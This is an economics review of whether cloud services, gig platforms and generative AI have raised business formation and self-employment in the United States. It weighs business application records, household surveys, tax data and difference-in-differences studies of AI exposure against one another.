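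In the affected industries, first funding rounds became 15% to 27% smaller relative to those in other industries, a drop of about $670,000 to $1.3 million. The number of start-ups raising a first round in the affected industries also rose, from about 375 a year before the cloud to more than 700 a year afterwards. In the other industries, it rose from 350 to about 450. At that growth rate, the affected industries would have had about 480 a year, so the cloud may have added 220 or more a year.

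The extra start-ups were riskier because cheaper trials led investors to back founders whose ideas they would previously have turned down. Suppose a start-up will be worth $30 million if its first trial succeeds and nothing if it fails. An investor needs at least a 13% chance of success to justify spending $4 million on the trial, but only 7% if the trial costs $2 million.

Ewens and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Founders in the affected industries became younger and less likely to have started a company before. Investors spread smaller sums over more companies, took fewer board seats, and were quicker to give up on a company. The start-ups failed more often, but those that raised a second round rose in value by 15% to 20% more than comparable companies elsewhere. This suggests the newcomers were less likely to succeed but worth more if they did, rather than simply worse companies.

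The study addresses the main alternative explanations. The results hold without 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture capital, and without companies connected to smartphone apps. The affected and unaffected industries had also followed similar trends before 2006.

This is the best evidence from before generative AI that setup costs can stop people from starting businesses, but it comes from a very small part of the economy. An extra 220 start-ups a year is about 0.04% of the 557,000 firms that Americans started in 2006. Most founders in Hurst and Pugsley's surveys were tradespeople, shopkeepers and professionals, who had never needed many servers. Between 2006 and 2015, the unincorporated share of workers fell from 7.3% to 6.4%, and the incorporated share from 3.8% to 3.7%. The recession makes those years hard to interpret, but the cloud clearly didn't produce a large national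 rise in self-employment.

The saving was also temporary. Among start-ups that survived three years or more, those in affected industries had raised as much money in total as the others. Renting let founders put off the big expense until they knew the business worked, but a company that grew still had to pay it. Dropbox, which stores people's files online, kept them on Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved them to its own because renting cost more at that size. One of its executives said, "Nobody is running a cloud business as a charity." A founder who relies on rented AI is in a similar position, because the bill rises as the business grows.

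### Platforms and the gig economy

Platforms such as Uber made it easy to find customers. In the Hoover Institution interview, Palagashvili explains their growth in Coase's terms. Few people would once have ridden across town in a stranger's car. Ratings and driver checks made this feel safe, and the app handled payment. A driver needed no reputation, advertising or card reader of her own. Many people expected this kind of work to replace ordinary jobs.

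In 2016 the labour economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger seemed to confirm that work was shifting away from traditional jobs. The US government hadn't surveyed alternative work since 2005, so they ran their own online survey in late 2015, with similar questions. "Alternative" workers were independent contractors and freelancers, on-call workers, temporary agency staff, and people whose employer supplied them to another company. Katz and Krueger found that these workers' share of the workforce had risen from 10.7% to 15.8% in a decade. Demo Memo (2016), a blog on demographic trends, reported that this meant 8.6 million more alternative workers and only 0.5 million more traditional ones. By those figures, alternative work accounted for nearly 95% of employment growth.

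Even if the five-point rise was real, it was not a boom in entrepreneurship, because temporary agency staff and many of the other workers in alternative arrangements are employees. Only about 0.5% of workers in the survey found customers through an online platform, so Uber and its competitors couldn't explain the rise.

The government repeated its survey in 2017 and found alternative workers at 10.1%, slightly below the 2005 figure. Independent contractors made up 7% of workers, the same share as in 1995 (Garin 2024, *Is gig work transforming the labor market?*). In 2019 Katz and Krueger reexamined their survey, the government's and the tax records, and concluded that alternative work had probably grown by only one or two percentage points. They thought their survey had shown a larger rise mainly because the job market was still weak in 2015, when people who couldn't find a regular job took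 whatever work they could get, and because it differed from the government's survey in ways that probably inflated the rise.

They concluded that the original estimate was much too high, but that the government's finding of no growth was probably too low. In the government's survey, one member of a household often answers for the others and may not know about a spouse's freelance work. The basic monthly questions also miss many second jobs.

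Tax records avoid some of these problems, because US firms must report what they pay contractors on Form 1099. Collins, Garin and colleagues used the full set of US tax returns in *Is Gig Work Replacing Traditional Employment?* and found that the share of the workforce with contract income rose by 1.9 percentage points between 2000 and 2016, close to the revised estimate. More than half of the rise came after 2013, and platforms accounted for nearly all of the post-2013 increase.

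The most recent figures are much larger. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) tracks payments from more than 90 platforms through which people sell their labour. The number of people receiving these payments rose from about 1.9 million in 2019 to about 5.6 million in 2023. Most of the increase came in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic sharply increased demand for delivery, and it lasted after the pandemic ended. The true growth may be somewhat smaller, because since 2017 some ride-hailing platforms have reported only drivers who take in more than $20,000. A driver below that threshold who switched to delivery could appear in the records for the first time without being new to platform work.

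Few platform workers made a living from the work. Before the pandemic, around 85% used it to supplement a job. Nearly all of the growth in driving and delivery came from people who took in less than $20,000 a year before expenses such as fuel. Turnover was also high, and 1.2 million of those who did platform work in 2020 had stopped by 2021.

Meanwhile, the number of people doing other contract work fell 11.5% between 2018 and 2023. Garin and colleagues estimate that contract work on and off platforms involved 11.2% of the workforce in 2018 and 11.3% in 2023, while the share of those workers who earned mainly from self-employment fell from 45% to 40%. Multiplying the two gives about 5.0% of the workforce in 2018 and 4.5% in 2023. The share of Americans living mainly on this kind of contract income therefore seems to have fallen while the number of platform workers tripled. Claim (a), that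 more people start, was true of platforms, but claim (b), that more people make their main living this way, was not.

By contrast, a survey described in *The Changing Nature of Work* found that 2.2% of workers had a platform job as their main job in a given week, and that platform work was the main source of earnings that week for 64% of those who did any. Unlike the tax study, the survey counted people who sell goods or rent out property online. People also tend to use platforms intensively for short periods, often after losing income elsewhere. Someone who delivers food full-time for two months between jobs earns mostly from platform work in those weeks but counts as an employee over the year. The year is the better measure for claim (b).

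Contractor forms (1099s) also miss people who sell directly to the public, such as a hairdresser paid by her clients. Garin and colleagues found a substantial increase in people who reported self-employment income but had no 1099. This could reflect real growth or a change in what people report. *Business Owners and the Self-Employed* (Goetz, Hyatt and colleagues, 2025) attributes a surge in self-employment in recent decades to platforms and the gig economy. *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?* (Garin, Jackson and Koustas) points to a US tax credit for low earners. The credit at first grows with earnings, so some people get more money back by reporting income from a small business. The paper traces most of the rise in reported self-employment after 2005 to people in the income range where the credit grows. Firms' reports of payments to contractors showed no matching rise.

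### What sellers earned

People who sell their own videos, writing, lessons or advice online resemble the founders AI optimists have in mind more than drivers and couriers do. They choose what to sell, and software gives them distribution that once required a publisher or a school.

Garin and colleagues count these sellers among the non-transport platforms, which include online tutoring, telehealth and sites that pay people for original content. About 150,000 more people earned money from content platforms in 2020 than in 2019. But most people on the non-transport platforms took in less than $5,000 a year, before expenses. By comparison, the man in Altman's example took in about $25,000 a month selling niche software.

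Many of these sellers surely never meant to make a living from selling, so the figure understates what a committed seller could expect. It still shows that easy entry is only weakly linked to earning a main income. If The Economist's comparison with YouTube holds, AI will produce many very small sellers.

People may also misjudge how much of their self-employment income they will keep. *The Changing Nature of Work* describes an experiment in which Edward Freeland, Andrew Garin and Dmitri Koustas asked people to compare a freelance job with an ordinary job at the same gross pay. Unless the researchers spelled out the costs, people greatly underestimated the taxes and expenses of freelancing. Those who were already self-employed made the same mistake. Some people who start a business because it seems to pay better than their job therefore probably overestimate what they will earn after taxes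 and expenses.

### Which premises held, and what is different about AI

In all three waves something a business needed became much cheaper, as premise 1 requires. The later premises did less well.

| | What became cheaper | Did more people start? | Did more people live on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and networks | Coordination and routine office work | Not at a higher rate, outside high-tech | No |
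| Cloud services | Servers, until the business grew | Yes, among start-ups with venture capital | Too few to affect national figures |
| Platforms | Finding customers and getting paid | Yes, by the million | Apparently not |

Premise 2, that the cost in question is what stops people from starting, held only for people who faced that obstacle. Servers were a serious obstacle for a web company but not for a plumber. Drivers lacked customers, and platforms supplied them, which is probably why platforms attracted so many more people than the cloud did. Platforms failed premise 4, that enough of the new businesses last and pay better than a job. Premise 5, that the advantage survives once everyone has the technology, held up poorly for computers, because a chain with 4,000 shops could get more out of the same software than an owner with one.

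Unlike platforms, generative AI does the work as well as helping to sell it. A driver's income depends on her hours, even with a better app, but a consultant whose software does the research and makes the slides can take on more clients. Earlier software also did some of a business's work, such as adding up the accounts, but it couldn't write a contract or build a website from a short description. So AI could raise what one person can earn alone, which platforms mostly failed to do.

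Of these technologies, the cloud is the most similar to AI in its effect on costs. Both replace a large expense before the first sale with a small one that grows with the business. The cloud did this for web companies, and AI does it for the far larger group of businesses that involve a lot of office work. If the cloud is a guide, many of the extra founders will have a low chance of success, and they will fail more often than earlier founders did.

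However, AI doesn't supply customers, as platforms do. Platforms grew quickly because a new driver could have a paying passenger within minutes, and the passenger had a reason to trust her. A new consultant can use AI to write a hundred pitches, but so can her competitors. Selling through an existing platform would solve part of the problem, but she would pay a fee and lose some control over her prices.

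What happened to travel agents could also happen to copywriters and others who sell work that AI can do. Travel agents' share of airline bookings doubled when computer reservation systems arrived. Then the internet let travellers search for flights and book them directly, and many no longer needed an agent.

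## How many people are starting businesses and working for themselves

Platforms brought in millions of new sellers without raising the share of Americans who lived mainly on such work. Similarly, national figures for 2026 show that Americans are applying to start businesses at a record rate, but the number who work for themselves has barely changed.

### A record and a flat line

People filed 5.62 million business applications in the United States in 2025, up from 5.21 million in 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Applications* (2026). They filed another 5.23 million in the first ten months of 2026, the most on record for those months, according to News Made Clear's *What does Kelly Loeffler's figure for new businesses count?* (2026). In *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, Duprey (2026) reports 501,609 applications for October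 and calculates that the monthly average since January 2025 is about 70% higher than in 2018 and 2019.

Business Report's *America’s startup boom is real, but it’s not creating as many jobs* counts 3.23 million business applications in the first half of 2026, the highest January-to-June total on record. The total is apparently not seasonally adjusted. Growth may have slowed since then, as the figure for October 2026 was less than 1% above the 498,416 that the U.S. Census Bureau had reported for October 2025.

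A monthly government survey of households, which sorts people by their main job, shows almost no recent growth in unincorporated self-employment outside farming. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Level* (2025) gives 9.06 million such workers for July 2025. Richter's *Self-Employed Workers (the “Gig Workers”), Part-Time Workers, and Multiple Jobholders* gives 9.07 million for July 2026, or 5.6% of all workers. The group grew by 10,000 people in a year when Americans filed roughly six million business applications.

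The survey is too noisy for the 10,000 figure to be precise. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, the same group grew by about 400,000 between September and November 2025, then shrank by slightly more in December. But even an error of 400,000 would be small compared with six million applications.

Richter is right that the current share is historically low, but most of the decline happened long ago. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonagricultural self-employment rate at 5.7 percent in fourth quarter 2023* (2024) shows that unincorporated self-employment fell from 7.7% of workers outside farming in early 1994 to 5.7% in 2017. The rate rose to 6.3% in 2021, during the pandemic, and was back at 5.7% by the end of 2023.

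These figures leave out owners who have incorporated, because they are legally employees of their own companies and the survey counts them as wage earners. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the number of incorporated owners grew 7% in two years, from 6.57 million in February 2024 to 7.03 million in February 2026, but the growth from January 2024 to January 2026 was only 2%.

Another 8.68 million people were self-employed in unincorporated businesses in the same month, bringing the total to 15.7 million, or just under 10% of workers. That is about the same share as in 2014, when Pew put it at 10%. The mix has changed a little, with incorporated owners rising from 3.7% of workers in 2015 to a bit over 4%.

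### What each figure counts

The two series can both be accurate. Applications measure how many people take a first step towards a business in a given month, while the survey measures how many people are running one as their main job. If owners quit as fast as new ones start, the total stays the same even when a record number start. Many applicants may also never start a business.

| Figure | What it counts | Main weakness | Latest |
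|---|---|---|---|
| Business applications | Requests for an Employer Identification Number | Includes businesses that never trade; misses gig workers who never apply | October 2026: 501,609 |
| High-propensity applications | Applications likely to lead to a business with employees | Misses most people who plan to work alone | October 2026: 144,314 |
| Applications with planned wages | Applications that give a date for the first wages | Misses owners who decide to hire later | October 2026: 34,131 |
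| Nonemployer statistics | Businesses with no paid employees, from tax records | Run years behind; mix main livings with sidelines | Too old to show the current rise |
| Household survey, unincorporated | People whose main job is their own unincorporated business | Misses side businesses, and owners who describe themselves as employees | July 2026: 9.07 million |
| Household survey, incorporated | People whose main job is at a company they own | The same | February 2026: 7.03 million |
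| Tax records of individuals | Income that people or their clients report | Miss unreported cash; change when tax rules change | Platform work: 2023 |

The nonemployer statistics would be the natural place to look for a boom in solo businesses, but they are out of date. The full title of *Business Owners and the Self-Employed* puts their number at 33 million, about twice the number of people in the household survey who work mainly for themselves. Some owners have more than one business, and the survey misses others, but sidelines must account for a large part of the gap. A count of solo businesses is therefore a poor guide to claim (b), that more people make their main living from their own business.

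The Census Bureau also estimates how many applications will lead to employer businesses, which it defines as those that owe payroll tax. It expects applications filed from January to October 2026 to produce about 282,000 employer businesses within a year of filing, News Made Clear reports. Applications from the same months of 2005 produced about 356,000, though the US population was much smaller then. Even this measure can include one-person companies, since an owner who incorporates and pays herself a salary owes payroll tax.

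In July 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau knew the actual outcomes only for applications filed by the end of 2022, according to its *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026). It projected the rest using a statistical model of how applications turn into employers. Because the model is based on earlier businesses, its projections could be too high or too low if founders now wait longer to hire, or start alone with AI and hire later.

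Officials sometimes count business applications as new businesses. In November 2026 Kelly Loeffler, head of the US Small Business Administration, wrote that Americans had created an average of 525,000 new businesses a month that year. News Made Clear traced the figure to business applications and called her description misleading. If each of those applications made one more person self-employed, the number of self-employed Americans would double in about two and a half years.

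### Where the extra applications are

An application counts as high-propensity if it comes from a corporation, mentions hiring, gives a date for the first wages, or is for a business in certain industries, such as restaurants, law and engineering. A graphic designer or management consultant who plans to work alone usually doesn't qualify. The monthly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *High-Propensity Business Applications* (2026) and *Business Applications with Planned Wages* (2026) therefore separate the likely employers in the boom from everyone else.

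| Monthly average | 2018–19 | 2022 | January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 292,000 | 424,000 | 523,000 |
| High-propensity | 111,000 | 143,000 | 147,000 |
| of which with planned wages | 41,000 | 48,000 | 36,000 |
| All others | 181,000 | 281,000 | 376,000 |

Between 2018–19 and 2022, about a quarter of the rise in applications was in high-propensity ones. Since 2022, these account for only about 4,000 of the 99,000 extra applications a month, and the other 96% or so are unlikely to lead to hiring. Applications with planned wages have fallen by a quarter. October's total of 34,131 was the lowest since the series began in July 2004, except for March and April 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

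Part of this pattern depends on a recent change of definition. When the Census Bureau released the January 2026 figures, it removed applications connected with internet sales from the high-propensity series, including for past years, according to its *Business Formation Statistics*. This lowered the September 2025 count from 197,091 to 140,816. High-propensity applications might have shown more growth if online shops were still included. But the fall in planned wages doesn't depend on how the Bureau classifies online shops, and it is the more direct evidence that few new owners intend to hire.

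A fall in hiring plans is consistent with the prediction that AI will create more entrepreneurs, because most people can live from their own business, as claim (c) predicts, only if most businesses stay tiny. But the fall makes the boom harder to verify, because new employers soon appear in payroll records, while solo owners may not appear in published statistics for years.

The increase in business applications is spread across many industries. *Application Accepted*, a Richmond Fed note by O'Trakoun (2026), compares February 2026 with the monthly average for 2010–19. Applications rose from 33,700 to 74,748 in professional services and from 33,515 to 76,926 in retail. They also doubled in construction and more than doubled in transport and warehousing, where office work is a smaller part of the job.

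O'Trakoun, who is more hopeful than most, expects the rise in applications since early 2025 to produce new businesses, because openings of new business establishments have historically moved closely with applications. His data on openings ended in mid-2025. News Made Clear, using later figures, found fewer new private-sector establishments with employees in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2022, although applications had risen a lot in between. The relationship between applications and openings seems to have weakened, at least for businesses that hire.

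### Sidelines and changes of legal form

If the new owners aren't hiring and aren't counted as self-employed, many may have kept their jobs, like an employee who runs an online shop on the side. Duprey suggests that people who have jobs but feel insecure are building a second income that costs little to set up. In October 2026 unemployment was only 4.1%, yet the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment was 48.0, well within the range typical of recessions.

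The household survey is a partial check because it also counts people with more than one job, which should include anyone with a wage job who also worked in their own business during the week the survey asks about. Richter reports that 8.58 million people had more than one job in July 2026. That is 5.3% of workers, in the middle of the range for the past 40 years. If millions of people had recently started side businesses that took up significant time each week, that share should have risen.

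This doesn't rule out sidelines, since the survey is known to miss many second jobs, and an owner who packs a few orders on a Sunday may not think of that as a job. But it suggests that many of the new sidelines are very small or not yet operating.

People also apply when they buy an existing business or change the legal form of one they own, so some applications don't come from new owners. A freelance translator who has worked for herself for ten years and now sets up a company may need a new number, even though her work hasn't changed. In the household survey, she moves from the unincorporated group to the incorporated one.

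This can explain only a little of the gap. Between February 2024 and February 2026, the number of incorporated owners grew by less than half a million, even on the more generous comparison, while Americans filed around eleven million applications.

### Fraud and businesses that never trade

Applications can overstate the number of new businesses because nobody checks that a business follows. During the pandemic, people had a reason to apply for an Employer Identification Number even if they had no business, because the Paycheck Protection Program, a federal loan scheme for small businesses, required one and little else.

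Tedeschi and colleagues, economists at the payments company Stripe, argue that fraud isn't behind the current rise. The loan scheme stopped taking applications in May 2021, and no federal subsidy offers a similar reward today. They also find in Stripe's payment records that businesses that joined in 2025 were about 30% more likely to take in $1 million within a year of going live than those that joined in 2023, and about three times as likely as those that joined in 2019. If a growing share of new businesses were fake or inactive, new businesses should be taking longer to reach a given level of sales.

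Stripe's data is good evidence that some of the boom is real, but much weaker evidence about the typical application for a tax number. Businesses join Stripe to take payments, so someone who gets a tax number but does nothing more doesn't appear in the data. Businesses that reach $1 million in a year are also a small and unusual group. Their share could triple even if most people who apply for a tax number never make a sale.

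Applications for online shops may not reliably measure interest in opening one. The Census Bureau removed these applications from its high-propensity series. Judging by the difference between the old and new versions, it removed roughly 30,000 for August 2025, 56,000 for September and 27,000 for October. Other revisions also affect these estimates, but interest in opening an online shop is unlikely to have nearly doubled in a month and then halved.

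The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) shows that applications to start retail businesses fell 29.7% from January to February. The drop of more than 32,000 was larger than the fall in applications across all industries. The IRS's online form had been down over New Year, which probably moved some applications from December into January, but the outage affected every industry and most of the others changed little in February.

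Jumps like these look more like batches of applications than separate decisions by tens of thousands of people. A batch could arise without fraud, for example from a course that teaches people to sell online or a company that files paperwork for its customers. Many of the resulting businesses may never sell anything. But online shops can't account for the whole rise, because applications in construction and professional services are also far above their earlier levels.

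### Tax rules

*The Imaginary “Boom” in the Small-Business Economy*, which Mises Wire published during the Biden administration, argues more broadly against reading much into business applications. It describes most of the new businesses as gig work or stopgaps, quoting the economist John Haltiwanger, who wrote in 2021 that much solo business activity was "supplemental and stopgap". It also argues that a planned tax change, requiring online platforms to report sellers' income above $600 a year rather than $20,000, pushed people with small incomes to get a tax number.

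The tax change may have contributed to earlier growth, but it doesn't explain the latest rise well. The lower threshold is no longer the law, yet applications kept growing through 2025 and into 2026. People who sell under their own names can also usually report the income under their Social Security numbers, so the rule gave them a reason to keep better records but not necessarily to file an application.

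Mises Wire's comparison with employment is also weaker than it looks. The article reports that applications had grown 37% since December 2019, while full-time jobs had grown only 1.5%. But applications are a monthly flow, and jobs are a total built up over decades. Even if every extra application had created a full-time job, total jobs would have grown by much less than 37%. The self-employment figures are a fairer test because they show whether applicants end up working for themselves, and so far they support the sceptics.

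### The missing self-employed

That test depends on the accuracy of the household survey, which may miss many self-employed people. *The 'Missing Self-Employed'* (Abraham, Houseman and Truesdale, 2026) uses the 2025 American Job Quality Study to show that the wording of standard survey questions probably leads interviewers to record many self-employed people as employees. Counting them correctly raises the share of workers who are self-employed in their main job by nearly 50%.

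A cleaner who works for two households, sets her own hours and pays her own tax may honestly answer that she works for those households. A programmer with a single long-term client could answer the same way. A survey that relies only on these answers will count both as employees.

The 50% is a proportional increase. If it applies equally to incorporated and unincorporated owners, the current self-employment rate of just under 10% becomes about 14%, or roughly one American worker in seven. That would be a big correction, but it would still leave about six employees for every self-employed person, so it does little to support claim (c).

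The correction also isn't evidence of a boom in self-employment, because Abraham and colleagues measured the missing group in only one year and can't show whether it has grown. If surveys have always missed about a third of the self-employed, the true rate is higher than the official one but just as flat. Platforms may have increased the missing share, because drivers and couriers might not describe themselves as business owners, but most of them have another main job.

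The self-employed people whom standard surveys miss are also unlikely to be behind the record applications. Compared with those the surveys find, they are more likely to have only one or two clients, work part-time, have started recently, hold a second job and report financial difficulty. People in this position may not think of themselves as having a business, and they have little reason to apply for an Employer Identification Number. If so, the official statistics have two separate gaps, because some applicants don't appear as self-employed and some self-employed people never applied.

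Many workers in the second group resemble the laid-off programmer who contracts for her old employer. Better survey questions would therefore raise the number of self-employed people by more than the number of entrepreneurs in the narrower sense.

### Other countries

Business registrations have risen outside the United States too. Tedeschi and colleagues report that since 2017 they have grown by roughly 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France, and that growth sped up noticeably in 2025. US applications in 2025 were about 60% above their 2018–19 average, so the American increase is not unusually large.

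Tedeschi and colleagues also use this to argue against fraud as the cause, because an American loan scheme or tax rule can't explain why more people register businesses in Finland. The comparison makes purely American explanations less likely, but registering a business is only a first step in these countries too. The figures don't show how many of the new French or Australian businesses have customers, or how many of their owners have kept their jobs. Growth since 2017 also includes several years before ChatGPT existed.

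Official figures for Britain don't show the same growth. Enterprise Nation, a support network for small businesses, reports that the number of UK businesses signing up to Stripe has doubled in two years, while new registrations at Companies House, the official register of companies, have barely changed since 2024. Tedeschi thinks solo business is probably growing about as fast in the UK as in the United States and France, and that the official figures miss it. This is plausible because British sole traders, who run unincorporated businesses, don't have to register with Companies House, whereas the French statistics include people who work for themselves without forming a company.

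But Stripe's sign-ups could double without any increase in the number of British businesses. Some new customers will have switched from a rival payments company, and others will be existing businesses that have started to sell online. Enterprise Nation also cites its own survey, which found that one in four working-age adults planned to start a business in 2026. If even a fifth of them had done so, Britain would have gained around two million new owners in a year, and the increase would show up clearly in any official statistics on work.

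## Whether generative AI caused the rise in new firms

Premise 3 is that cheaper tasks lead more people to start businesses. Business applications are at a record, but AI may not be the reason. US applications had already risen by about 45% between 2018–19 and 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that period. The boom might have continued without generative AI. Economists have therefore looked at whether the number of new firms grew fastest in the industries and places best able to use AI.

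### How the comparison works

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, as the study of cloud services did. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) gives monthly business applications for 19 US sectors, and two sectors are enough to show how the method works.

| Monthly applications | October 2022 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 52,600 | 76,700 | +45.8% |
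| Construction | 42,900 | 46,000 | +7.1% |

Each sector's growth, the first difference, includes the effects of anything that affected the whole economy over those years, such as interest rates. Subtracting construction's growth from professional services' growth removes these shared effects and leaves the second difference, 38.7 percentage points. AI can do far more of a consultant's work than a roofer's, so if AI leads people to start firms, a gap like this should appear after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

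The gap between sectors more and less exposed to AI measures its effect only if they would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the sectors moved together beforehand. In Gallacher's data, they did for the two years before ChatGPT.

Gallacher extends the comparison to all 19 sectors with an index of AI exposure, which runs from −2.00 for agriculture to 2.04 for finance and insurance. Each extra unit of exposure is associated with about 15 percentage points more growth in applications. This relationship predicts the gap between professional services and construction quite well, but it also predicts growth of about 44% in finance, the most exposed sector, where applications grew by only 6.7%. Applications to start management companies, which hold and run other businesses, nearly doubled, but from only 3,200 a month. When Gallacher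 gives larger sectors more weight, the estimate falls to about 12 points. With so few sectors, a couple of unusual ones can change the estimate substantially.

The timing also doesn't fit a simple ChatGPT effect. More exposed sectors pulled ahead briefly in early 2023, then fell back for about a year. The gap is statistically significant in every month only from May 2024, and it was still widening in March 2026. Gallacher suggests that founders experimented at first, and that a second wave came as more people adopted AI and agents became able to handle whole workflows. This is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact, and something unrelated to AI could also have begun in 2024. Gallacher's average effect for the whole period since November 2022 is only about 5% per unit of exposure, and the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

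### Why the estimates run from 4% to 20%

Bena and colleagues measured each industry's exposure to AI by what people ask it to do. They took the share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude that concerned each of about 19,000 work tasks, used those shares to score occupations, and scored each industry by its workers' occupations. They compared industries above and below the median exposure, before and after generative AI spread in late 2022.

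In data for 2020 to 2024 from Data Axle, a commercial database of US businesses, the study found that the number of new single-location firms grew over 20% more in exposed industries. In the Census Bureau's data on business applications up to April 2025, it found a gap of only 3.8%.

Much of the discrepancy probably comes from how finely each source divides the economy. Data Axle's data can be used to compare narrow industries, but the monthly application figures cover only about 20 broad sectors, which mix very different businesses. Professional services, for example, includes both software consultants and vets.

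Suppose AI raises the number of new firms by 20% in exposed narrow industries and has no effect elsewhere. Suppose also that these industries provide 60% of the new firms in the "exposed" broad sectors and 40% in the others. New firms then rise by 12% in the first group and 8% in the second, and comparing the two gives a gap of just under 4%. If the two groups were the same size, the national increase in this example would be about 10%, so the 3.8% would understate it.

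The Data Axle figures may instead overstate the rise in new firms. A business application is only a form, while Data Axle relies on traces such as directory listings, state registrations and utility connections. If AI helps founders put up a website sooner, Data Axle may find firms it would once have missed, and its count would rise without any more firms existing. Bena and colleagues also appear to give each narrow industry equal weight, so an industry that goes from 10 new firms to 12 would count as much as one that goes from 10,000 to 12,000. The 20% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a typical exposed industry, but a poor one for the country.

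Two other American estimates fall in between. *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, finds that firm formation rose by over 10% more in industries where AI can help with the early work of starting a business. It uses language models to score each industry from entrepreneurship handbooks and case studies, and checks the scores against a survey of 582 new entrepreneurs. *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, by Marchesi and Tang, describes an early version of this work and already finds a significant increase in data ending in the third quarter of 2023. That is hard to reconcile with Gallacher's timeline, in which the effect had faded by then.

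The dissertation also tests why more firms appeared. The increase was largest where AI can help and where founders need to experiment to learn whether an idea works. This resembles what happened with cloud services. The dissertation found no sign that AI led to more firms by filling gaps in founders' skills, which counts against the hope that it will bring in people who don't feel able to run a company.

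Gupta and colleagues studied the kind of start-ups that seek venture capital. They divided the United States into 8,665 markets, each one industry in one state, and found that the number of new start-ups rose about 6% more in markets with above-median exposure. Investors who had previously favoured exposed markets made 7% to 8% more first investments after ChatGPT's release, and their average first investment was about 12% smaller. Cheaper trials again seem to have led investors to back more founders with less money each.

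The existing start-ups that Gupta and colleagues tracked aren't typical new businesses. They had 11 employees on average and had raised about $3 million, and more than a third were in information technology. Bena and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their Data Axle data cover ordinary businesses too. They found a larger increase outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the states with most of the venture capital, and in counties with few workers who specialised in the new firm's industry. So the effect isn't limited to Silicon Valley, though it may still be weaker among the shopkeepers and tradespeople who make up much of self-employment.

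### Whether the new firms use AI

An industry is exposed if its founders could use AI, whether or not they did. Exposed industries might gain firms for reasons unrelated to AI.

Bena and colleagues searched company blogs, job advertisements and interviews for evidence of generative AI use at 44,000 start-ups. They found documented internal use at about 13%, though many more surely use it without saying so in public. The documented share rose sharply after 2022, and the link between an industry's exposure and its share of AI-using start-ups became stronger. Gupta and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, the share of job advertisements mentioning tools such as ChatGPT or Claude rose by 1.4 percentage points more at a start-up whose tasks were all exposed than at one with no exposure. Both checks suggest that the exposure measures pick up real use, but they don't show that a founder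 would have stayed in a job without AI.

Among start-ups founded since 2023 that Bena and colleagues could classify, 43% offered a product or service that depends on generative AI, which is a more awkward finding for premise 3. Someone who sells AI scheduling software to dentists has a business because there is a new product to sell, and perhaps not because her own paperwork got cheaper. In a sense AI caused both kinds of company, but only those made possible by cheaper paperwork support the argument that cheaper tasks will turn people in ordinary occupations into owners. The market for AI products may also fill up, as markets for new products usually do.

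An earlier wave of AI had a much narrower effect. *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship* (Yan and Zhou, 2026) studied the years after the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning, the technique behind today's models. It found almost no overall effect on how many people started companies, but a 58% rise in the yearly chance of founding one among people with research experience in highly exposed industries. Generative AI takes much less expertise to use, which could explain why the recent estimates are larger and cover more industries.

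### Solo businesses

None of these studies isolates people who work alone, who matter most for the prediction. Palagashvili comes closest by subtracting high-propensity applications from the total, which leaves mostly applications from people with no plans to hire. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, these rose 26.8% in the exposed group (professional services, information, education and finance) and fell 0.4% in construction and wholesale trade. High-propensity applications in the exposed group fell 6.4%, so all of that group's growth came from people unlikely to become employers.

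The size of the gap depends on the comparison group, and Palagashvili's contains only two sectors. In Gallacher's figures, which cover all applications since October 2022, wholesale trade fell 18%, the largest drop of any sector. Arts and entertainment rose 13% and administrative and support services 15%, although both have below-average exposure to AI. A broader comparison group would probably have shrunk the gap. In her favour, Palagashvili told the Hoover Institution that her two groups had moved roughly in parallel since 2015, including during the pandemic boom, before they diverged in 2024.

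She found a similar pattern in the household survey, which doesn't depend on applications. In her Hoover Institution interview, she said the number of self-employed people without employees had risen 7.9% in exposed sectors and fallen 2.1% in the comparison group. In the ten most exposed occupations, the number was 20% higher in 2025 than the average for 2022–23, while in the ten least exposed it barely changed. Among management analysts, who are mostly consultants, the share working alone rose from 5.6% to 7.0% by early 2026. The survey reaches about 60,000 households a month, so the figures for a single occupation are based on few people.

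These results can be reconciled with the flat national total, because AI may be changing which Americans are self-employed more than how many. Unincorporated self-employment barely changed in the year to July 2026, so if more consultants were working for themselves, fewer people in other occupations must have been.

Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports a broader analysis by a research institute at Nasdaq. Applications from one-person firms had risen more than 20% since early 2025, and nearly half of that growth came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology and finance. The rest came from industries that use it less. AI can help a delivery driver or a shopkeeper too, but such a large rise in those industries suggests that something else is also increasing applications. The report attributes part of the rise to changes in the tax rules for online sellers.

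### Remote work and other explanations

The industries that can use AI are largely the ones where people can work from home. Steven Davis raised this with Palagashvili in the Hoover Institution interview. Companies had grown used to working with people they never met in person, which made it easier to hire a freelance consultant. Palagashvili agreed, and suggested that AI may be a second shock on top of the pandemic.

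Gallacher tested remote work directly, and the results are the most serious problem for the American studies. Across the 19 sectors, AI exposure and the share of jobs that people can do from home have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean they always move together. When the calculation includes both, neither has a clear effect. Gallacher then tried 82 narrower industries, giving more weight to those with more applications. On its own, AI exposure predicted about 16 points more growth per unit. Once Gallacher added remote work, the AI effect disappeared, while the remote-work effect stayed large and statistically significant.

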